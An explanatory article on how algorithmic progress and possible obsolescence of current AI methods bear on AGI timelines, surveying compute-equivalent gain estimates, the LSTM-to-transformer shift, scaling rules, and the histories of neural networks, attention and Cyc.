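# How future algorithms could make current approaches to AGI obsolete, and what that means for AGI timelines

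## What it means for an AI approach to become obsolete

An approach to artificial intelligence (AI) becomes obsolete when a later method does its job so much better that nobody has a reason to build on the older one. This has happened several times in the field's history. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, and most forecasts of when it will arrive, called AGI timelines, rely on current methods. If something replaces those methods before AGI exists, the forecasts may be wrong, though it isn't obvious whether AGI would come sooner or later than predicted.

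### The terms

Some forecasters use a more demanding definition of AGI than others. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson (2023) defines it as AI that could readily perform practically every cognitive task as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably rearrange their work around the AI within a year. Davidson's standard is higher, because no well-educated adult can do the cognitive work of a tax lawyer, a radiologist and a chip designer. Two forecasters who agree about the technology can therefore still give different dates for AGI.

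A careful timeline spreads probability over many years. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding (a milestone well short of AGI) by the middle of 2027, a 50% chance by the middle of 2032, and a 90% chance by 2085. Something could go wrong with present methods in the half-century between the last two dates. These forecasts also change quickly. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

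An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for computing something, and in AI the word covers the procedures by which a system learns. Nearly all leading systems are neural networks, programs with billions of numbers that a learning algorithm adjusts in small steps to improve the outputs. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers first train to predict text across an enormous body of writing, which is called pretraining. They then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful outputs, such as a program that passes its tests. LLMs are usually built on the transformer, a design from 2017. Its central mechanism is attention, which lets the network weigh each part of a passage against the other parts.

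The present approach combines large transformer-based networks, pretraining on human data, and further training by reinforcement learning. Researchers measure the amount of calculation this takes, called compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP).

A paradigm is a family of methods that share a basic way of learning or representing knowledge. Where one paradigm ends and the next begins is a matter of taste. Helen Toner, in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, pictures a tree of possible technologies, with today's LLMs far out along one branch. On that picture, the last ten to fifteen years of progress all happened within one paradigm, and even the transformer was only a big improvement. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of the AI company OpenAI, instead recalled two or three "seismic shifts" over the same period that changed how the whole field looked, and he expected more of them.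 He was speaking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Two people could therefore agree on how AGI will be built and still disagree about whether it needs a new paradigm.

### Four things a later method can do to an older design

Calling an AI design "obsolete" can mean that a later method supplies a part it lacked, makes it more efficient, uses it as a component of something larger, or bypasses it, but the design becomes irrelevant only if it is bypassed.

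Karpathy's early work is an example of a reasonable design that failed because it needed a part nobody had yet. In an OpenAI project called Universe, Karpathy tried to build an agent (a program that takes actions on its own) that would learn from rewards to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. But a program that presses keys at random almost never succeeds at anything on a web page, so rewards came too rarely for it to learn. In Karpathy's account, the agent lacked representations, the useful internal picture of text and screens that a network acquires in pretraining. Developers now train computer-using agents with much the same aim, but they start with a pretrained LLM.

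A less dramatic kind of change keeps the basic design but gets better performance from the same amount of training compute. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, took about as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released five years later. The newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Both are transformers that predict text, and the improvement came from better data and better training recipes.

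Game-playing programs are an example of absorption, because an old technique, tree search, survives as part of a newer approach. Tree search works through possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, and it is far older than modern neural networks. By itself it never reached the level of the best human Go players, because the possibilities in Go multiply too fast. Combining it with reinforcement learning produced programs that beat those players, and Toner includes this combination among the advances of the past decade.

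The long short-term memory network (LSTM) was a standard design for handling text before the transformer. It reads a passage one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. The transformer took over the same job, and in experiments that Epoch AI describes, its advantage grew with compute. This is an example of a bypass, because a team building a leading language model today doesn't need the LSTM as a part or as a starting point.

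A new algorithm can make one older design obsolete and another practical. LLMs made keyboard-and-mouse agents viable, but they also replaced many of the networks trained for a single task, such as translation. The claim that "future algorithms will make today's AI obsolete" is therefore too broad to justify changing a timeline. Today's work would remain useful if future algorithms made LLMs cheaper, added a missing part to them, or used them as one component of a larger system.

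### Three quantities behind every date

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) argues against forecasters who reason from computing power. It breaks the timing of AGI into three factors: the computing power available over time, the growth of knowledge about cognition and algorithms, and a function that gives the computing power needed to build AGI at any given level of that knowledge.

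In symbols, let *C*(*t*) be the compute that the largest project can put into training in year *t*, let *K*(*t*) be the state of knowledge in that year, and let *R*(*K*) be the compute requirement at knowledge *K*. AGI becomes possible in the first year when

*C*(*t*) ≥ *R*(*K*(*t*)).

"Possible" is the right word because somebody still has to spend the money and do the engineering. Davidson defines the requirement more precisely by imagining that experts with a given year's knowledge receive the compute and then have roughly two to five years to experiment with it and design the training run. The available compute, *C*, is the number of dollars a project spends multiplied by the FLOP each dollar buys.

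*C* is the easiest of the three quantities to measure, and *R* is by far the hardest. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gave a median requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and also worked out what would follow if the median were about 10³¹, a hundred thousand times lower. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report, which Davidson built on, gave some probability to the possibility that no amount of compute would be enough with 2020 methods.

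A project can choose among designs, so *R* is the lowest requirement among the designs that someone knows how to make work. The four effects change this comparison in different ways. Finding a missing part gives a finite requirement to a design that had none. A more efficient recipe lowers a requirement that was already finite. Absorption creates a combined design with its own requirement, and a bypassed design drops out of the comparison because something else does the job with a lower requirement.

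An example with invented numbers shows how better methods could change the date of AGI. Suppose the largest project's compute is 1 unit in year 0 and grows tenfold every two years, and that AGI would take 1,000,000 units with the methods of year 0. The table compares three futures. In the first, methods don't improve. In the second, the compute required falls tenfold every two years. In the third, it falls at the same rate, and a breakthrough in year 3 cuts it by another factor of 100.

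| Year | Compute available | Requirement, methods frozen | Requirement, steady progress | Requirement, steady progress plus breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 12 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | below 1 |

The supply of compute is the same in all three scenarios. It meets the requirement in year 12 if methods don't improve, in year 6 with steady progress, and in year 4 with the breakthrough.

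Forecasters often fold the falling requirement into the supply side instead, through a quantity called effective compute. They fix a reference year and ask how much the requirement has fallen since. If it has fallen a thousandfold, each FLOP now goes as far as a thousand did then, and

effective compute = physical compute × gain from better algorithms since the reference year.

In year 6 of the steady future, 1,000 physical units times a gain of 1,000 makes 1,000,000 effective units, exactly the year-0 requirement. The crossing falls in the same year either way. The convenience is that one fixed target replaces a moving one, and the growth rates of spending, hardware and algorithms simply add up. (How large the gain has been in reality is a separate and rather contentious question of measurement.)

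A single multiplier assumes that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, but Epoch AI warns that some methods save much more on large training runs than on small ones. The measure fails entirely if the old methods lacked something AGI requires. No amount of compute would then have produced AGI with them, so the gain would be an infinite quantity divided by a finite one, and effective compute would have no meaningful value. Davidson's framework explicitly avoids this case by assuming that some amount of compute would have sufficed in 2020, and that AGI will come from improving and scaling methods within the current paradigm rather than from discovering a new one.

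### Why obsolescence can move a forecast either way

A new method cannot by itself raise the requirement, because *R* is set by the workable design that requires the least, and adding another design can only lower that minimum or leave it unchanged. At worst, a new method can draw effort away from better ideas. Karpathy thinks something like that happened in the years after 2013, when much of the field was training reinforcement-learning agents on games, and he called it a misstep.

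Even a real saving should change an AGI forecast only if the forecaster didn't expect it. Anyone who expected the steady progress in the table has already assumed a tenfold saving every two years, so a new technique that delivers only that much gives them no reason to change their predicted date.

Timelines can also lengthen if researchers discover that the present approach cannot reach AGI, or could do so only at an absurd cost. They would then have to backtrack on Toner's tree and try another branch, possibly one that doesn't use neural networks. The obstacle would have been there all along, but the forecast would have to be revised because it had used too low a value for *R*.

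If the design behind the table's steady-progress column turns out in year 5 to be a dead end, the year-6 date no longer holds. If researchers then find a working replacement in year 10 that needs 10,000 units of compute, AGI becomes possible immediately, because the largest project already has 100,000. In that case, the date depends on how long the search for ideas takes. If the replacement needs 1,000,000 units and that requirement doesn't fall, they must wait until year 12 for enough compute.

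News that the current approach has failed should change a timeline more if the forecast relied heavily on that approach. For example, a forecaster might think that the approach has a 60% chance of working, that AGI will certainly arrive within ten years if it works, and that there is a 25% chance of something else producing AGI in that time if it doesn't. The forecaster's overall probability of AGI within ten years is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70%, and should fall to 25% after news of the failure. A colleague who gave the approach only a 20% chance but otherwise agreed would start at 40% and also fall to 25%, a drop of 15 percentage points rather than 45.

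Replacing an approach after AGI arrives does not change the arrival date. The replacement may well happen quickly, since Davidson expects AGI to multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold, and some of that effort would presumably go into finding better designs than the one that produced AGI. A forecaster can consistently expect LLM-based systems to reach AGI in 2029 and nobody to be building LLMs by 2035.

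## How far better algorithms have cut the cost of training AI

Researchers measure how much less compute it now takes to do something that an older AI system already did. They can't measure how fast the compute requirement for AGI is falling, because nobody has built AGI. They usually express the reduction as a factor per year, and recent estimates for language models range from about 1.6 to 20. The estimates differ partly because of noise and partly because the reduction can depend on the size of the training run.

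### Compute-equivalent gain

Algorithmic progress is usually measured by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match an older method's performance. A method that needs a third of the compute has a gain of 3. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain as a function of scale. If the old method uses compute *C* and the new one needs *C*/*f*(*C*) to match it, the gain at that scale is *f*(*C*). A single figure such as 3 is the gain at one value of *C*.

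Whether *f* changes with *C* depends on the two methods' scaling laws. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its compute, size or data. For language models the error is usually the "loss", which is low when the model gave a high probability to the words that actually came next. Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss *L* can never fall below some floor *E*. The part above the floor shrinks as a power of compute:

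old method: *L* − *E* = *a* × *C*^(−α)

new method: *L* − *E* = *b* × *C*^(−β)

The exponents α and β are the steepness of the two lines on a graph with logarithmic axes. To match the old method at compute *C*, the new method needs an amount *C*′ that makes the two right-hand sides equal. Solving for *C*′ gives

*C*′ = (*b*/*a*)^(1/β) × *C*^(α/β)

and therefore

*f*(*C*) = *C*/*C*′ = (*a*/*b*)^(1/β) × *C*^(1 − α/β).

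If the two lines are equally steep, the power of *C* is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method's line is steeper, the power is positive and the gain grows with scale for as long as both formulas hold.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted such curves to the transformer's predecessor, the LSTM, and to a modern transformer. With a floor of 1.9, they got *a* = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM, and *b* = 86.2 and β = 0.093 for the transformer. The power of *C* is then 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, and the formula gives these gains:

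| Compute spent on the LSTM (FLOP) | Compute a transformer needs for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 94 |
| 10²² | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 340 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 3.6, although neither design has changed. (The LSTM runs behind the fit stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so everything below the first row is extrapolation.)

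### Measurements from 2012 to 2023

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made an early measurement of this progress in image recognition. They trained networks, mostly from public code, and recorded how much compute each one needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in the field. Matching it meant reaching 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, with an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses. By 2019, EfficientNet could do this with 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the compute needed had halved every 16 months. Moore's law implies only an 11-fold improvement in chips over the same years. Cotra's Bio Anchors report drew on this estimate for its forecast.

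The 44-fold figure depends partly on when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet was within half a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images, and stopping there would have reduced the figure to 30. The choice of accuracy target can matter much more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy (on a stricter measure that allows only one guess) and every 0.67 months for 88%. The pace also varied by task. In translation, Hernandez and Brown found that the 2017 transformer matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute.

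Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took a statistical route. They gathered published results for 231 language models, tested on a few standard collections of text, and started from a scaling law in which loss depends on the number of parameters *N* (the adjustable numbers in the network) and the amount of training data *D*. Then they let every parameter and every word of data count for more as the years passed:

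*L* = *A* / (*N* × e^(*pt*))^α + *B* / (*D* × e^(*qt*))^β

Here *t* is the year, and *p* and *q* are the yearly rates of improvement. In the best fit, the required compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

The paper's best-known number, a 22,000-fold gain, comes from extrapolating roughly that pace from 2014 to 2023, though later work usually gives the starting year as 2012. Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive and noted that their data contain no gain of even 10,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so hardware and spending still contributed more than algorithms. Their method also could not separate better algorithms from better training data. Versions of the formula in which the exponents changed over time fitted nearly as well, so they could hardly tell from the data whether progress came from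 a steady stream of improvements or from a few whose benefits grow with scale.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more basic objection. The formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms in a given year, which is plainly false. Laboratories also choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller trials. If those with the best methods also use the most data, some of the gains from better methods will appear to come from data, and the formula will underestimate algorithmic progress. It will overestimate progress if good methods let laboratories use less data. In Whitfill's simulation, where the true rate was 45% a year, a moderate correlation between algorithm quality and data use lowered the estimate to 16.5% or raised it to 93%, depending on the direction of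 the correlation.

Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress is too high. Controlled experiments put the exponent on data at about 0.37, but their fit gave about 0.04. If the fit understates how much extra data helps, it attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time, and so to better algorithms. Whitfill's rough correction divides the rate of progress by nine, which would lengthen the halving time from eight months to about six years. Whitfill offers this only as a first pass, and the two exponents could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their sample.

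### Newer estimates

The estimates from 2025 and 2026 disagree with one another even more. Researchers made new estimates partly because the old tests of language modelling are a poor measure of what people now want from AI, while newer benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by fitting 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, to a single scale of capability. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same, and counted any improvement that compute didn't explain as algorithmic progress. Their central estimate was that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. Most of that range comes from the Llama families, which contain only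 four models each. The first two generations imply 4-fold to 5-fold a year and the third implies 20-fold, for reasons that are not fully understood.

A higher estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a level of capability, finds the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measures how fast the required compute fell. The weighted average was a 60-fold reduction per year, and the median was 16-fold. The overall expectation for the coming year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

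Catch-up rates probably overstate how fast the compute needed to reach an entirely new capability is falling, which matters for forecasting AGI. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and gets similar performance with far less compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher model's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. But the teacher has to be trained first, so distillation mainly helps companies that are catching up and does little for the first to reach a capability.

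Ho, the lead author of the 2024 and 2025 papers, has since given a best guess of 10-fold a year in Epoch AI's newsletter, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This guess includes post-training, the reinforcement learning and other training that follows pretraining, which the older estimates mostly miss. Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and an estimate of threefold a year based on the falling prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware.

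The most recent experiment found the slowest progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public body of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. The combination of the newest recipe and text improved on the oldest by a factor of 1.57 a year.

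| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | none |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language-model pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability across 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing capabilities | 20 | 2–200 |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 |
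| Patel and Han | Small pretraining runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |

The ranges aren't comparable, since some are 95% intervals, some are 80% intervals, and Patel and Han's covers only one standard deviation. Theirs is narrow because they ran a controlled experiment, but it doesn't cover larger runs, newly created data or reinforcement learning, and they attribute much of the past two years' progress to reinforcement learning. "Several-fold a year" is a fair summary for AI as a whole, and the evidence doesn't yet support a more exact figure.

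### Where the gains came from

The higher figures imply an oddly large gain between models with similar designs. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so at 10-fold a year its methods should be about a million times more efficient. Yet Epoch AI notes that the two designs are not so different. Both are transformers, with a number of changed parts.

One explanation is better data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that it accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress, though there are signs that algorithms themselves have begun to contribute more. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages. They now use carefully selected text, much of it written by other models, and spend billions of dollars a year on data. In Patel and Han's experiment, the newer text produced a 12-fold gain over the six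 years, while the newer recipes produced only a 3.7-fold gain.

Multiplying those two numbers gives 44, but the joint rate of 1.57 a year compounds to only about 15, so savings measured one at a time evidently can't just be multiplied together. The data gains also may not hold at the frontier. A small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully selected data, whereas a very large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Patel and Han also warn against using their result to judge the value of model research, because much of that research went into keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which compute savings on a small run don't measure.

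The other explanation is scale. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divided advances into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help at large scale but do little or even hurt at small scale. They classed the transformer as compute-dependent and estimated its gain at 20-fold to 50-fold from the results in the original 2017 paper. They then trained small language models of two sizes. The compute-independent techniques gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent ones made the models worse at the smaller size and roughly matched the baseline at the larger size. This improvement with size is the expected trend, but none of the compute-dependent techniques outperformed the baseline in the experiment.

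Gundlach and colleagues tried to break the 22,000-fold gain into its parts. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time to see how much performance suffers. Starting from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a commercial model, they swapped individual parts for older versions and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A newer way of keeping signals inside the network in a steady range reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each layer) by a factor of 1.17. Changes to the learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

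Here too, the combined gain was smaller than the individual results implied. When the researchers reverted four components at once to make a "retro" transformer, the individual results predicted a gain of 3.55 for the modern version, but the measured gain was 1.33. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. They explain this with an analogy to cars. A Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the parts around it wouldn't fit, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates each part's contribution.

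The small-scale total came to a factor of about 76, even after including generous estimates from other papers for better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and mixture-of-experts designs (which run only a few specialised parts of the network for each word). That leaves a factor of roughly 290 to explain.

So they trained each design at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 29 million for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. The retro and modern transformers improved with compute at similar rates, with exponents of 0.089 and 0.093, so the gain from the small changes since 2017 seems to stay roughly constant as compute grows. The LSTM's exponent was only 0.067. The transformer's advantage over it grew from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4, and extrapolating to 2017 training budgets gives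 about 77-fold. The 2024 statistical estimate for the transformer was 7.2-fold (interval 3.3 to 45.7), and some of the disagreement presumably comes from pooling models of very different sizes into one number.

Their other scale-dependent change was a correction to the rule for dividing compute between network size and training data. A developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade one against the other, since training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that put most of any extra compute into size. In 2022 a team at Google DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that size and data should grow about equally. The older rule was wrong partly because it came from experiments on small models. Following it wastes little compute near the scale of those experiments,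 but more at larger scales. Under Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the gain from switching to the newer rule is about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 7-fold at 10²³.

They then put everything together for a typical large training run of 2023, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
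| Everything else, mainly mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms because gains multiply. A 3,360-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.1-fold a year. It is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold figure, and better data or many small improvements might explain the gap. At only 10¹⁶ FLOP of training compute, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives over a decade.

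These results depend on a very long extrapolation. The published multipliers fit the curves only if 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is the transformer's compute budget. An LSTM would then need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, over a hundred million times the compute of the largest LSTM in the experiment. If the LSTM gets the 2023 budget instead, as in the first table of this section, the early-style transformer's gain with Chinchilla's rule drops from about 1,300 to about 230. The total is also very sensitive to the difference between the exponents. Making that difference 25% smaller or larger changes the total from 3,360 to 485 or 35,860, even when the curves still have to agree with the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

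The LSTM's exponent may be better than the experiment found, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. But the experiment could also understate the transformer's advantage, because the models read only 128 units of text at a time and transformers tend to do relatively better on long passages. Treating mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain is questionable too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two papers in which the gain grows with compute, though they disagree about its size. One puts it at 7-fold for 10²² FLOP and the other at 20-fold for 10²⁰. The 88% figure is more robust than the 3,360 figure, because the two big changes account for most of the logarithmic gain across the range of exponents tested. However, the 88% is a share only of the gain that Gundlach and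 colleagues could reconstruct, and they tested neither data nor anything after 2023.

### What a yearly rate leaves out

A better method can look unremarkable in the small tests where researchers first try it. If the fitted curves for the LSTM and the transformer are extended to smaller amounts of compute, they cross at around 10¹³ FLOP, below which the LSTM would be the better choice. The exact crossing point is unreliable because the fit starts at 10¹⁶ FLOP, but other researchers have also found LSTMs more efficient at small scale. A laboratory without much compute might have tried the transformer and reasonably abandoned it. A successor to the transformer could already have been published with similarly unremarkable results.

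That argument deserves less weight because most ideas that look mediocre at small scale really are mediocre, and plenty of promising ones fail at larger scale. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Epoch AI described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Forethought adds that as training budgets grow, a method that improves faster with scale becomes harder to miss. If the transformer had not been invented until 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by so much at today's scale that its inventors could hardly fail to notice. Compute for training leading language models is growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so a method that needs a hundred times more compute to show its advantage would stay hidden for roughly three years.

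The measured rate also depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but using the same algorithm. Their efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, if the gain over those is a constant twofold. Both figures are correct, but a forecaster would be wrong to take the 63% as evidence that researchers were still finding better algorithms.

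Forecasts of effective compute that project physical compute and algorithmic gains separately assume that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace if compute stopped growing. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold algorithmic gain from 2017 to 2025, when compute grows as it actually did, with a 155-fold gain for training runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The doubling time rises from about 7 months to about 13, and nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. If spending on compute levels off, a forecast that keeps the old rate of algorithmic progress will probably be too optimistic.

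None of these rates measures the chance that something will replace the present approach. Compute-equivalent gain compares two methods on a task that both can do, and measurement usually starts when some system first does the task, so it leaves out the breakthrough that made the task possible. Hernandez and Brown thought their 44-fold figure missed most of the progress because it excludes the ideas that led to AlexNet. They guessed that scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing program, to match AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken a thousand times more compute than AlphaGo used.

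The trend also contains very few large changes. If one change of architecture supplied 72% of the reconstructed gain, the seemingly smooth rate over eleven years mostly reflects that change and the growth in compute that followed it. If such changes occur at random, one in eleven years is statistically compatible with an average rate anywhere from one every two years to one every four centuries. Forethought suggests that larger budgets may make previously useless methods useful, in which case the past rate could be either too high or too low as a guide to the future. And if Toner is right that the transformer was not a new paradigm, the period behind the 22,000-fold figure contains no change of paradigm.

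## Why some old designs become workable and others are bypassed

Yearly rates of algorithmic progress describe designs that already work. For a design that doesn't work yet, the best evidence is what happened to earlier designs that also didn't work at first, and their outcomes varied widely. Neural networks disappointed people for decades and then succeeded with their central idea almost unchanged. Cyc, an attempt to write down human common sense by hand, took about 2,000 person-years of skilled work, but methods that used none of that work now do many of the jobs its founder had in mind.

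### Neural networks

Different obstacles have held back neural networks at different times. The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated in 1958, had a single layer of adjustable weights, and a single layer cannot compute even "one or the other, but not both". Networks with more layers can, but nobody then had a practical way to train them. Backpropagation made this practical by working backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much each weight in each layer contributed. Several researchers found the method independently before it caught on in 1986.

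In 1989, more than twenty years before the modern boom, Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network that read handwritten digits from US postal codes. It had fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, learned from 7,291 tiny images, and took three days to train on a workstation. The design already worked, and the trained network misread 5% of the test digits.

Karpathy rebuilt the network in 2022 to see what had improved since 1989. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank digits from a later collection to the same size. The copy misread 4.09% of 2,007 test digits, close to the original's error rate. It trained on a laptop in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster than the original.

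Karpathy then added newer methods one after another. The error measure that is now standard for sorting things into categories removed every mistake on the training images but left the test error slightly worse, at 4.38%. A newer rule for adjusting the weights brought it down to 3.59%, and training on copies of the images shifted by up to a pixel brought it to 2.19%. The last step, to 1.59%, came mostly from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that no single part becomes indispensable. More data helped too, though by less:

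| Test digits misread | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 4.09% | 2.74% |
| Modern methods | 1.59% | 1.25% |

Compute is harder to fit into that table. Training the 1989 network for longer barely reduced its errors. More compute would have helped by allowing a much larger network, which Karpathy didn't train. A researcher who took all these ideas back to 1989 would soon have needed a bigger computer to make further progress. Even the small network took nearly four times as long to train with the modern methods, which would have meant almost 12 days on the old workstation. Karpathy also noted that many later inventions matter only in much larger networks.

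A digit reader that is already 95% accurate has little room to improve, so the experiment probably understates how much data and compute help with harder problems. AlexNet, the 2012 photograph classifier, was recognisably descended from LeCun's network. It had about 60 million adjustable numbers and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games. It also used dropout, but much of what had been missing came from outside AI research, from people buying games and posting photographs online.

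### Attention

Attention began as a repair to another design. In 2014 a neural translation program typically used one recurrent network, often an LSTM, to read the source sentence and compress it into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a second network to write the translation from that list. Long sentences came out badly, because the list had no more room for forty words than for four. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention as a remedy. Before writing each word, their program scored every source word for relevance and took a weighted average of what the first network had stored about them. In the form that transformers use, the calculation is

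output = Σ *wᵢvᵢ*, where *wᵢ* is proportional to exp(*q* · *kᵢ* / √*d*).

Here *vᵢ* is the content stored for word *i*, *kᵢ* is a list of *d* numbers that labels it, and *q* is another list of *d* numbers for the position the network is working on. The more closely *q* matches *kᵢ*, the more weight word *i* gets.

This helped immediately, but the recurrent network still had to finish each word before starting the next, so a chip that can do thousands of multiplications at the same time sat mostly idle. That limitation held attention back for three years, while it was used as an addition to recurrent networks. The 2017 transformer dropped the recurrent network and kept attention, adding information about each word's position because attention alone ignores word order. It could then process all the words of a passage together during training, although the number of comparisons grows with the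 square of the passage's length. The largest version was trained in three and a half days on eight GPUs.

### Cyc and hand-built knowledge

Expert systems were the commercial success of AI in the 1980s. An engineer interviewed a specialist, such as a chemist or a doctor, and turned the answers into if-then rules for a program to apply. These programs failed in silly ways outside their narrow subjects, and the computer scientist Douglas Lenat blamed a lack of common sense. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to give programs that common sense.

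Lenat (1995) described Cyc as an expert system whose subject is all everyday objects and actions. It has to know, for example, that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table isn't a table. Encyclopedias leave such facts out because their writers assume that every reader knows them, so Cyc's staff looked for places where ordinary text relied on unstated knowledge. A sentence about leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet" makes sense only to someone who knows that horses have heads and barns don't. A staff member would generalise that fact as far as possible while keeping it usually true, then write it in formal logic.

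Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, show how Cyc reasons from such rules. In their example, Cyc is asked whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The rules include that people love their children, that a daughter is one of a person's children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that the accomplishments of people you love make you happy, and that happy people smile. Cyc assumes that the person is not smiling and combines the rules two at a time until it reaches a contradiction, so it concludes that the person is smiling. The steps serve as the explanation, which is an argument rather than a proof because each rule has exceptions.

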